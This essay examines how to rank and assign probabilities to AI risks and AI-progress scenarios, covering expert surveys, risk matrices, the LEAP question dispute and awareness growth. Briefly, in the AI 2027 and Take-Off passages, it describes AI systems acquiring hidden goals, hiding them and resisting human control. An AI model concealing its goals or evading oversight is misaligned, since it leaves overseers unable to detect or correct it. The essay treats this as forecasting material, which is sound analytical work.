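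For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. In instructions published with the data, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to go by the worst harm if several kinds were possible. Experts divided the points twice, once assuming that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

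The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The range in brackets is a 95% interval, which reflects how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
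| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Neighbouring ranks are practically tied. Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth in average severity, while practical measures lowered the typical risk by 0.44. The chances of catastrophe differ more, and a difference can be real even when the intervals overlap, as all of these do. If the answers about different risks were independent, the gap of 8.7 points between dangerous capabilities and false information would be about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. The gap of half a point between dangerous capabilities and weapons would be only about an eighth of its standard error.

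The order also depends on what is measured. Competition ties for first place on severity but comes fourth of these five on the chance of catastrophe. With practical measures, that chance is 7%, well below the 12% for environmental harm, which isn't among the five most severe risks. A heading in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists competition as one of the three most severe risks, but the paper's conclusion leaves it out of a list of four important ones.

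When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities fell to joint fourth with 21.6%. Disinformation campaigns were just ahead of it with 22.1%, a difference of about one person, since a little over 200 people finished the study. Overreliance on AI came eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity.

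Part of this difference may come from who answered. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so a different, overlapping group rated each of the 24 risks. The groups ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who specialise in a risk may be more worried about it than others are.

The risks overlap, so the limits for exclusive outcomes don't apply here either. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe with no new measures, so the probabilities add up to at least 180%. Overlapping risks can have such a total, but a reader can't infer from a risk's rank how likely it is, or add the figures to find the chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the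 experts for that chance.

One good reason to prefer the study's ranking to its probabilities is that overstatement may distort only the probabilities. Saeri and colleagues accept that specialists in AI risk may give higher probabilities than good forecasters would. If the specialists overstated every risk threefold, all the probabilities would be wrong, but the ranking would stay the same. This argument holds only if they overstated all the risks about equally, which is hard to assume when each risk had its own raters. Even then, a government would learn more from a group of five or so leading risks, in no particular order, than from a list numbered 1 to 24.

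### Likelihood on one side, damage on the other

Organisations often rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. A risk's priority depends on the box it falls in. Kilian's survey form links to a standard matrix as an example for respondents.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in 2008 that a matrix can give a higher priority to the smaller of two risks. This can happen with the likelihood bands on Kilian's form and the financial bands from the Delphi study. For example, one risk might have a 45% chance of causing a $150 million loss, and another a 40% chance of causing a $9 billion loss. Both losses are in the "severe" band, which runs from $100 million to $10 billion. The matrix ranks the first risk higher because 45% is in the 41–60% likelihood band and 40% is in the 11–40% band. But the first risk's expected loss is $67.5 million,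 while the second's is $3.6 billion, more than 50 times as much.

Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than picking at random when the more likely harms tend to be milder. Many AI risks follow this pattern. Chatbots make small mistakes every day, while the disasters that worry people most have never happened.

Averaging severity levels can cause the same trouble, even when the probabilities are accurate. On the Delphi scale, a risk that is certain to kill 1,000 people is level 4. A risk with a 50% chance of killing two million people (level 5) and a 50% chance of injuring a few (level 2) averages 3.5. The second risk ranks lower, although its expected death toll is a thousand times higher.

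People who defend matrices reply that they are for sorting risks and starting a discussion, often when nobody has the numbers a better method would need. This is a fair defence of using a matrix to find the risks that need a closer look. A risk in a higher band than another on both scales always has the larger expected loss, so the matrix ranks such pairs correctly. But if risks were spread evenly over a five-by-five grid, only about a third of pairs would be like this (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32). To compare the risks in the other pairs, whoever sets the budget needs at least a rough probability and a rough figure for the damage.

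## What does it mean to give an AI scenario a probability?

Someone who gives a scenario of several pages a 25% chance could mean that everything in it will happen, that events will go broadly that way, or that it will turn out closer to the truth than the other scenarios in the set. The first probability is usually close to zero because so many details would have to be right, the second depends on what "broadly" covers, and the third depends on the other scenarios.

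### Three sets of scenarios for 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four scenarios. If progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 can do little more than they could in late 2025. If it slows, they can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, they can do many professional tasks that take people a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at most or all kinds of thinking.

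The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, has five scenarios. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, used three.

| | OECD | UK | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Progress Stalls, Progress Slows | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | slow |
| Continued progress | Progress Continues | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | moderate |
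| Fastest progress | Progress Accelerates | Take-Off | rapid |
| Does the set cover every future? | no | no | yes, if each future counts under its best match |
| Likelihoods | none | "outside the scope" | 28%, 49% and 23%, first reported as chances |

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. In a chapter called "Which futures are plausible?", they add that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then reach a plateau. It isn't obvious which scenario this would be, because progress would have stalled by 2030 but AI's capabilities might be closer to those in "slows" or "continues".

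The same chapter comes close to ranking the scenarios, because the performance that the consulted experts expected in 2030 matched the two middle ones. Readers could easily conclude that these are the likeliest, though an expert who expects progress to continue might still give acceleration a 30% chance. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, and none of the eight questions they list called for a probability. They report only that the experts found a wide range of futures "plausible", from a plateau to, for some of them, superintelligence. "Plausible" here means roughly what Kent wanted analysts to mean by "possible".

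The Government Office for Science defends scenarios as a tool for situations where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. It says that calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty, which is true, but a probability is meant to express uncertainty.

A better reason to leave out probabilities is that the British scenarios assume the UK government takes no action, so that officials can test policies against them. The probability of a scenario as written would therefore depend partly on how likely the government is to do nothing. A useful number would have to be conditional, such as a 20% chance of Transformation Economy if the government does not intervene. The five scenarios can also overlap or follow one another, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%.

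The office did not choose its scenarios for their likelihood either. For its first set, in 2023, it took five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The new set uses much the same framework, with six uncertainties.

Even so, the office does judge likelihood in its key findings, where it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI up to 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and nations compete at that level, so the office evidently thinks this part of the scenario is less likely than not.

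### Twenty-three percent of what?

Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The average expert's answers were 23% for "rapid" progress and 28% for "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". But in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported the 23% and 28% as the chances that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble those scenarios.

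Within days, Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to the survey's scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it resolves most customer complaints. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thought this was AGI or close to it, and that calling it "slow" might lead respondents to raise their expectations. She later put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, replied that most of these capabilities seemed close to what AI could already do in 2025.

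Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, answered that respondents had to choose the best match, so a world with even less progress would still count as slow. That means the list covers every outcome, but the labels could still have affected the answers. Tereick pointed out that experts gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them did not seem to find it wildly ambitious. Bouchard replied that nobody could measure the effect of the wording without testing a second version of the question.

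She is right, and the institute's own work suggests that a question's format can have an enormous effect on the answers. In an earlier survey that she cites, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Murphy thought this problem was particular to very small probabilities, but agreed that wording matters and said that LEAP was testing for such effects.

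Bouchard's second objection was that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that she has a 55% chance of winning. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the mathematics, and a simplified version goes like this. A panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks that if it happens, 85% of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 20% will choose it anyway. The share she should expect is

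0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

The institute scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is 35%, although she believes 23%. If it scored them by the size of the error without squaring it, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

The calculation can also be run backwards. If p is the probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share that would choose it if it didn't, then the expected share is s = pa + (1 − p)b, and

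p = (s − b) / (a − b)

Suppose two panelists both answer 23%. One expects the share to be 85% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't, so she gives rapid progress a chance of only about 5%. The other expects 60% and 0%, so he gives it about 38%. A reader can't tell from the survey question and their answers which of them believes what.

Bouchard illustrated her objection with a volcano. If the question is what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted, the true answer will be close to either 0% or 100%, so she could not see how anyone would express a 51% chance. If the answers are scored by squared error, though, the best answer would be 51%. The method works well for volcanoes because the experts will agree about what happened, but much less well for "rapid progress", where they probably won't. In either case, respondents have to know how the institute scores their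 answers and do some arithmetic in the middle of a long survey.

At least one forecaster on the panel, David Mathers, misread the question. He had cited the results to Bouchard as evidence that she should change her mind about AGI, but largely withdrew the argument after he realised that he had taken the question to be about the chance that each scenario would get the most votes.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. According to the new wording, the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The institute defended its choice of question on the grounds that forecasts of a vote in 2030 can be scored, while people may never agree on whether progress "really" was rapid. Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, added that the question lets a stubborn panelist report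 what his colleagues will think, and that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the other findings stood, since this was one of 18 questions, but thought its results would always need a caveat. That seems right, because even after correcting its description of the question, the institute couldn't find out which question each person had answered.

titotal suggested asking for the probability of each scenario directly, and then asking separately how the panel would vote. The Forecasting Research Institute used a clearer form of question in spring 2026, when it asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel still decides the outcome, but the answer is a probability of one defined event.

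### A longer list, a different probability

Suppose a minister has read the OECD and UK sets and, lacking any probabilities, treats the scenarios in each set as equally likely.

| Set | Stalled or slower | Continued | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, four scenarios | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| UK, five scenarios | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| UK, grouped into three speeds | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The minister's probability that progress will stall or slow falls from 50% to 40% when she puts down one document and picks up the other, and to 33% if she weighs the three speeds in the British set instead of its five scenarios. She has learned nothing about AI in between. The OECD simply has two scenarios for slower progress and one for continued progress, while the British set has two of each. (The sets also define slow progress differently. Even the lowest level of capability in the UK set is well above that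 of 2026, so it has no real equivalent of a stall.)

People's probability judgements change with the way the possibilities are divided up, an effect called partition dependence. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies in which people gave probabilities for lists of events or ranges of a quantity. When the researchers divided the same possibilities differently, the probabilities shifted towards an equal split of the new list. Fox and Clemen think that people start by giving every entry the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

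Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance that progress will stall or slow, but the probability she states is only halfway between an equal split among the scenarios and her own view. With the OECD's list she would say 35%, halfway between 50% and 20%. With the UK's five scenarios she would say 30%, and with three she would say about 27%.

This might help to explain why the public in the LEAP results gave the rapid scenario 26%, compared with the experts' 23%, despite expecting slower progress than experts on most questions. If people who know less stay closer to an equal split, the public's answers should be pulled more strongly towards 33%. This is only a guess, because the confusing question could also have caused the difference.

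A longer list can also improve a forecast. Someone who sees "progress stalls" as a separate entry may realise she had forgotten it, and should then raise its probability. To see how much the list itself matters, a survey could divide the same futures in two ways and show each version to half of the respondents. It could also ask directly for the probability of one defined event, but a yes-or-no question is a list with two entries, so it may pull people towards 50%.

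### Why a better story is a worse bet

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, data and the design of AI systems. A market correction in 2028 pushes developers to sell the models they already have. Populist parties campaign against AI, companies hesitate to give it much autonomy, and AI adds little to economic growth. These details make a slowdown easier to believe because a reader can see how it would happen.

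Each detail also makes the scenario less probable, since progress could slow without a fall in the markets. Yet people often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone, which psychologists call the conjunction effect. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment at a 1982 forecasting conference. One group of professional forecasters and planners estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together.

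No participant contradicted himself, since each saw only one version. The forecasters who saw only the suspension probably couldn't think of a likely reason for it, while those who also read about the invasion had one. That can be a legitimate reason to change one's mind. If a scenario shows a reader a new way AI progress could slow, she should raise her probability of a slowdown, but her probability for the whole scenario must still be lower than her probability of a slowdown.

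In other experiments, Tversky and Kahneman found that far fewer people made the mistake when asked how many of 100 people fitted each description. A reader of Slow Burn could use this method by imagining 100 futures in which progress slows and estimating in how many of them the markets fall in 2028.

### The most likely year and the most likely story

*AI 2027* is much more detailed than any of the official scenarios. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, almost month by month as its AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman. China steals one of the company's models, and a whistleblower leaks a memo about a misaligned successor. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the developers race ahead and lose control and another in which they slow down. The AI Futures Project said it aimed for predictive accuracy, whereas the British scenarios were described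 as "not predictions".

In November 2025, the project added a note to clear up a misunderstanding about the date. It explained that when it published the scenario, it considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but its medians were somewhat later. These views are consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 8% in 2030, and 46% later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, even though she thinks there is an 84% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. Her median is 2030, because that is when her cumulative probability first passes 50%.

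The other events in the story make it less likely still. If she gives the theft a 40% chance, assuming that AGI arrives in 2027, and the leak a 30% chance, assuming both AGI and the theft, the three together have a probability of about 2% (0.16 × 0.4 × 0.3). The full scenario contains many more events.

A detailed scenario can be improbable and still be more likely than any equally detailed alternative. If a scenario has ten independent yes-or-no details, each with a 70% chance of being right, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. Each of the 1,023 other combinations of those details is less likely. An author who wants to tell a single story has good reason to choose this one, but she should expect some of its details to be wrong (three, on average).

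In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a year of the story would take about 18 months. The project was grading its own work, and the first year was the easiest to predict. The result is still reasonable evidence that the project understands where AI is heading, and that it expected measurable progress to come sooner than it did. But it is little evidence that the theft or the leak will happen, because a scenario can get most of its early details right and still have almost no chance of coming true as a whole.

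People who debate whether *AI 2027* is likely are usually arguing about broader claims, such as that AI systems will be able to automate AI research within a few years and that this would quickly lead to superhuman AI. Those claims can have substantial probabilities even if the storyline has a tiny one, so showing that the storyline is improbable doesn't refute them. A gripping storyline is also no extra reason to believe them.

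### The planners who refuse to give numbers

The oil company Shell made scenario planning well known. In the early 1970s, before the 1973 oil crisis, Pierre Wack and his colleagues there wrote scenarios that included a sharp rise in the price of oil. Wack wanted the scenarios to change how managers saw the oil market, and a forecast would not have done this because managers could simply accept or reject it.

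Peter Schwartz, who later led scenario planning at Shell, advised against assigning probabilities to scenarios in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) because managers would be tempted to take only the most likely one seriously. He also warned against using three scenarios, because people tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. LEAP used three scenarios, and its panelists expected about half of the votes to go to the middle one. It is hard to tell whether they had good reasons for this or favored that scenario because it was in the middle.

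Stephen Millett defended the opposite view in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009). He had worked at Battelle, an American research organisation that built scenarios with a method called cross-impact analysis. Experts first give a probability to each possible outcome of each uncertainty, such as cheap or expensive computing power. They then judge how much each outcome would raise or lower the probabilities of the others, and a computer program works out which combinations fit together. Millett treats the probabilities as expert judgements that people can discuss and revise, not as measured frequencies.

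Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, examine both traditions and question whether "plausible" is a much better standard than "probable". People tend to find a story plausible when it fits what they already believe, so a set of plausible scenarios may leave out the ones that would challenge them most. Ramírez and Selin think scenarios should cause some discomfort. One reader found LEAP's slow scenario almost impossible, and another found it almost achieved. By Ramírez and Selin's reasoning, this disagreement would be a good reason to discuss the scenario further, whatever its probability.

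Schwartz's worry about how managers behave is reasonable, but leaving out the numbers doesn't prevent that behaviour. A minister who sees four scenarios without probabilities can still pick the one she finds most convincing, which may be the one with the most vivid details. She can also treat all four as equally likely, but then her probabilities depend on which scenarios are on the list. The British office's advice to test a policy against every scenario avoids both mistakes only if one policy does best in all of them. If one policy does better than another in four scenarios but much worse in the fifth, someone has to judge how likely the fifth is.

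### From stories to questions

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Planners would first write scenarios to widen their view of what could happen. For each scenario, they would then identify events that would occur early if the world were heading that way, and turn these into precise questions with deadlines. Forecasters would answer the questions with probabilities. A cluster of answers could show which scenarios were becoming more or less likely, though no single answer would reveal which future is coming.

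The opening claim about OpenAI can be turned into one such question: by the end of 2027, will the company have published a success rate of at least 80% for its agents on its own four-to-eight-hour research tasks? Suppose a forecaster treats the OECD's four scenarios as broad classes and places every possible future in the class it matches best, so her probabilities must add up to 100%. The second column of the table shows her current probability for each class, and the third shows how likely she thinks a "yes" would be in that class. The figures in the table are invented.

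| Scenario class | Probability now | Chance of "yes" in this class | Probability after "yes" | Probability after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 10% | 1% | under 1% | 14% |
| Slows | 30% | 10% | 10% | 39% |
| Continues | 40% | 35% | 47% | 37% |
| Accelerates | 20% | 65% | 43% | 10% |

To get her overall forecast for the question, she multiplies the second and third columns row by row and adds the products, which gives 30%. To update after a "yes", she divides each row's product by that total. For acceleration, this is 0.2 × 0.65 / 0.30, or about 43%. A "yes" would more than double her probability of acceleration, and a "no" would halve it.

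A planner who refuses to give scenarios probabilities could still use the third column. A "yes" is 6.5 times as likely if progress accelerates as if it slows, so it would multiply the odds of acceleration against slowdown by 6.5, whatever they were before. She would have to estimate how likely the event is within each scenario, but this is easier because the scenario describes the world in which the event would happen.

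The questions have to distinguish between the scenarios. Both of the UK's slower scenarios include a market correction in 2028, so a question about share prices would not separate them. The two scenarios in which progress continues differ mainly in what happens to jobs, so a question about employment among office workers would be more useful for that pair. When several questions measure the same thing, such as benchmark scores that rise together, the extra questions add little to the first.

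Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried something similar for AI. They wrote four scenarios set in 2030 and held a workshop with about 20 professional forecasters and subject experts. On average, only five or six people answered each forecasting question, and the organisers warned that the results had low to moderate resilience.

The hardest problem is that some of the most important parts of a scenario may not produce an early sign, and a larger group would not solve it. In Take-Off, AI systems acquire hidden goals by accident in training and use their growing influence to resist control. Forecasters can answer questions about benchmark scores, spending and known incidents long before 2030. But if the systems hide their goals well, the answers could be much the same as in a future where AI is safe.

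## Does a ranking still inform when the outcomes cannot be listed?

*Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* (Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, 2022) reports that planners at Shell left out probabilities partly because probabilities need a complete list of exclusive outcomes, and the planners thought nobody could write one for the distant future. A ranking can hold without a complete list, because one future can be more likely than another whatever else might happen. But the limits that a ranking places on probabilities do assume a complete list. For example, the first of four ranked futures must have a probability of at least 25% only if the four cover every possibility.

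### A row for everything else

The forecaster who ranked four ranges of growth in METR's time horizon for 2027 covered every figure METR could publish, but not the possibility that it publishes none. Governments might ban the models it tests, for example, or AI agents might change so much that the length of a task stops meaning anything. She could add both to her list and still miss something. To be sure the list is exhaustive, she needs a catch-all entry, "something not on this list", with probability c.

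If she doesn't rank the catch-all, the listed futures share the remaining probability, 1 − c, and their order still holds. With n listed futures,

p₁ ≥ (1 − c)/n and pₖ ≤ (1 − c)/k

where p₁ is the probability of the first listed future and pₖ that of the one in k-th place. Since (1 − c)/k is never more than 1/k, the old upper limits hold even if nobody knows c. Slow growth, in third place, still has at most a third. The lower limit for the first future disappears, because a large enough c can push it as close to zero as one likes.

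She can get a lower limit back by ranking the catch-all along with the rest. The table shows the possible probabilities in each case.

| | Complete list | Catch-all not ranked | Catch-all ranked last | Catch-all ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 25–100% | 0–100% | 20–100% | 0–50% |
| moderate | 0–50% | 0–50% | 0–50% | 0–33% |
| slow | 0–33% | 0–33% | 0–33% | 0–25% |
| explosive | 0–25% | 0–25% | 0–25% | 0–20% |
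| something else | not on the list | 0–100% | 0–20% | 20–100% |

A ranking sets a lower limit only on the probability of its top entry. If that entry is the catch-all, the forecaster has told her readers that her list probably misses a lot, but fast growth could again have a probability near zero. Whatever she does with the catch-all, if one of the four listed futures occurs, the chance that it will be fast growth is at least 25%.

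### How large a gap can a decision bear?

In the earlier example, the ministry's ranking guaranteed that hiring AI inspectors now was better than waiting by at least $250,000 on average. Suppose that in an unlisted future, hiring now would be $2 million worse. The smallest possible advantage of hiring now, in millions of dollars, is then

0.25 × (1 − c) − 2 × c = 0.25 − 2.25c

This is positive only while c is below 0.25/2.25, or about 11%. Above that, hiring now may still be the better choice, but the ministry can't be sure from the ranking. For instance, if the four listed futures had relative probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the advantage among them would be $1.5 million, and hiring now would stay ahead until c reached about 43%.

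Ranking the catch-all last doesn't help enough, because its probability, c, could still be 20%. With all five entries at 20%, hiring now is $200,000 worse. It would be enough for the forecaster to judge that explosive growth, the least likely of her four futures, is at least twice as likely as everything she has left out. Then c can be at most one in nine, where the two policies have equal expected results, so hiring now can't have the worse expected result.

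The $2 million is harder to defend than any value of c, since nobody knows what inspectors would be worth in a future that nobody has described. If the smallest advantage among the listed futures is m and the loss in the catch-all is L, the ranking settles the choice only while

c < m/(m + L)

With a loss of $10 million, the limit falls from 11% to about 2.4%, and with a loss of $500,000 it rises to 33%. The ministry has more control over L than over c. For example, it could hire the inspectors on one-year contracts, so that a mistake costs little whatever happens. The list of futures can be much less complete when a plan is easy to reverse.

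### Comparing without counting

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that many probabilities have no numerical value, and that people can compare some of these but not others. On this view, a forecaster may reasonably judge fast growth more likely than slow growth and have no opinion on how either compares with the catch-all.

In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who treated probability as degree of belief, asked what conditions an orderly set of comparisons must meet. Unlike Keynes, he assumed that a person can compare any two events. He required that the comparisons contain no cycles and that no event be ranked less likely than an impossible one. His most important condition was that adding the same outcome to both sides of a comparison doesn't change which side is more likely. If a stall is more likely than acceleration, then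 "a stall or a treaty" must be more likely than "acceleration or a treaty", provided that no two of the three can happen together.

It would be convenient if every ranking that met these conditions fitted at least one set of probabilities. In 1959, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg proved that some don't. Their counterexample needs five outcomes, of which exactly one will occur. Suppose the outcomes are V, W, X, Y and Z, and a forecaster makes these four judgements:

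- "V or X" is more likely than Y.
- "V or Y" is more likely than "W or X".
- "X or Y" is more likely than "V or Z".
- "W or Z" is more likely than "V, X or Y".

Each judgement looks harmless, and she can rank every other combination of the five outcomes without breaking de Finetti's conditions. But if probabilities matched all four judgements, those of the likelier sides would add up to more than those of the other sides. Both sums contain V, X and Y twice and W and Z once, so they are equal, and no such probabilities exist.

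A bookmaker could take advantage of this. Suppose the forecaster holds four tickets, one for the side of each comparison she considers less likely, and each pays a dollar if its event occurs. She should be willing to pay a small fee to swap each ticket for one on the likelier side. After four swaps, she has paid four fees, and her tickets pay exactly the same total as before in every outcome.

If a forecaster ranks only single, mutually exclusive futures, some set of probabilities will always fit her ranking. There may be none once she also compares combinations of futures. A catch-all category encourages such comparisons, since readers will want to know whether "a stall or something else" is more likely than acceleration. With a handful of futures, a short computer program can check whether any probabilities fit all of her comparisons.

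### When somebody thinks of a new future

Lists of possible futures also get longer. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI progress continues at its present pace, 30% that it accelerates and 20% that it runs into technical limits. A colleague then mentions that an international treaty might halt it, which she had never considered. This is called awareness growth. The usual rule for updating probabilities doesn't cover it, because that rule applies only when one learns that a possibility already under consideration is true.

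The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in 2013, which they named "reverse Bayesianism". In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person strikes out the possibilities that the evidence has excluded and scales up the rest. Under their rule, she adds the new possibility and scales down the old ones, keeping the ratios between them the same:

P₊(A)/P₊(B) = P(A)/P(B)

where P is her probability before she became aware of the new possibility and P₊ her probability afterwards. If she gives the treaty 10%, she multiplies the other three figures by 0.9 and gets 45%, 27% and 18%. Continued progress was two and a half times as likely as technical limits before, and it still is. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the same rule to someone who draws objects one at a time and sometimes gets a kind she has never seen. The relative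 likelihoods of the familiar kinds stay as they were.

If the rule always held, discovering a new possible future would never change the order of the old ones, wherever the new one ranked. That would be a strong argument for publishing a ranking of AI's futures even when the list is obviously incomplete.

A ranking can reverse when someone thinks of a new possibility. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which hadn't occurred to him. Suppose he had given an affair 80% and a warm friendship 20%. Once he considers a party, he might give them 30% and 70%, and it would be odd to call him irrational, because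 a party would also explain the evidence that had pointed to an affair.

Forecasts of AI are open to the same kind of reversal. Suppose a forecaster ranks fast growth above slow growth because test scores have risen steeply, and then somebody points out that the test questions may have been in the models' training data. If she had never considered that possibility, it weakens her evidence for fast growth in particular, and she may well put slow growth first. Steele and Stefánsson give an example from the history of science. Once physicists had heard of Einstein's special theory of relativity and come to accept it, they changed their minds about how likely various claims about the speed of light were.

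Even dividing the old possibilities more finely can change their order. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a filmgoer with poor French and German wonders what the local cinema will show. He has considered the film's language and whether it is a thriller or a comedy, but then realises that the dialogue could also be easy or difficult. He thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy dialogue, which he associates with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before.

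Defenders of the rule can say that the person first becomes aware of the new possibility, with the old ratios unchanged, and then revises his beliefs in the light of it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) makes a similar separation formally. If a person becomes aware of a new possibility and also learns an ordinary fact between two interviews, the probabilities she reports at the second will reflect both changes, so an observer could think she had broken the rule even though she followed it. Steele and Stefánsson reject this defence for their own examples because nothing causes the supposed second step, since the man learns nothing after he thinks of the party. I find this convincing, but for someone who relies on a published ranking, the ranking is out of date whether the order changes in one step or two.

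In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020), Anna Mahtani identifies a problem that is harder to explain away. She compares two situations that start with the same probabilities.

In one case, you are staying at a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear singing from the shower. You give the landlord and Bob 50% each. Then you realise there could be another tenant. In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that tails always shows a lion. You give heads and the lion 50% each. Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge on tails. The figures below for the new possibilities are only examples.

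| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shower | landlord 50%, Bob 50% | landlord 40%, Bob 40%, other tenant 20% |
| Coin | heads 50%, lion 50% | heads 50%, lion 40%, Stonehenge 10% |

In the shower case, the landlord and Bob stay equally likely, and the chance that the singer is a tenant rises from 50% to 60%. In the coin case, heads and tails must stay equally likely, so any probability given to Stonehenge must come from the lion. Both cases start with the same probabilities, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can give both answers. Mahtani's explanation is that people already have attitudes to possibilities they haven't consciously considered. Someone who hears about another tenant may be mildly interested or astonished, depending on how well he knows the flat, which suggests he already had some attitude to that possibility.

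Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by dividing awareness growth into two stages. A person first revises the set of possibilities she is considering, then extends her beliefs to the new set. On this view, Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second.

Suppose a forecaster gave "progress stalls" 20%, and the only cause she had thought of was investors losing patience. She then learns that a blockade could cut off the supply of chips. If she based her 20% on how often technologies stall for any reason, the total should stay at 20%, with part of it now assigned to the blockade. If she based it on investors alone, the total should rise, perhaps enough to move a stall above another future in her ranking. A reader who sees only the ranking can't tell which case applies unless she also explains how she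 reached her judgement.

### Why not just give the catch-all a number?

It would be simpler for the forecaster to give "something else" a probability from the start. When she hears of a treaty, she moves part of that probability to a new row. If "something else" had 10% and she gives the treaty 6%, 4% remains and the probabilities of the other futures don't change.

De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends this approach. Her example is an unopened parcel that contains a book. The recipient thinks the book may be a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. On de Canson's account, when he hears of them, he learns to tell apart possibilities he used to lump together, and no new possibility comes into existence. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning can therefore handle awareness growth, as long as it includes a catch-all.

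Most of the philosophers de Canson discusses object to assigning a probability to the catch-all, "everything else", because they see no principled way to choose the number. Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of this probability. Richard Bradley asked on what basis anyone could set it, given that we know nothing about the possibilities the catch-all contains. Steele and Stefánsson add that a person can define "everything else" only against some complete set of possibilities, which the person doesn't have. They concede that this argument may prove too much, since people have beliefs about plenty of things they can't spell out precisely. For example, I may think it 30% likely that a mechanic will find "something wrong" with my car without being able to name a single part. De Canson considers the whole objection unfounded.

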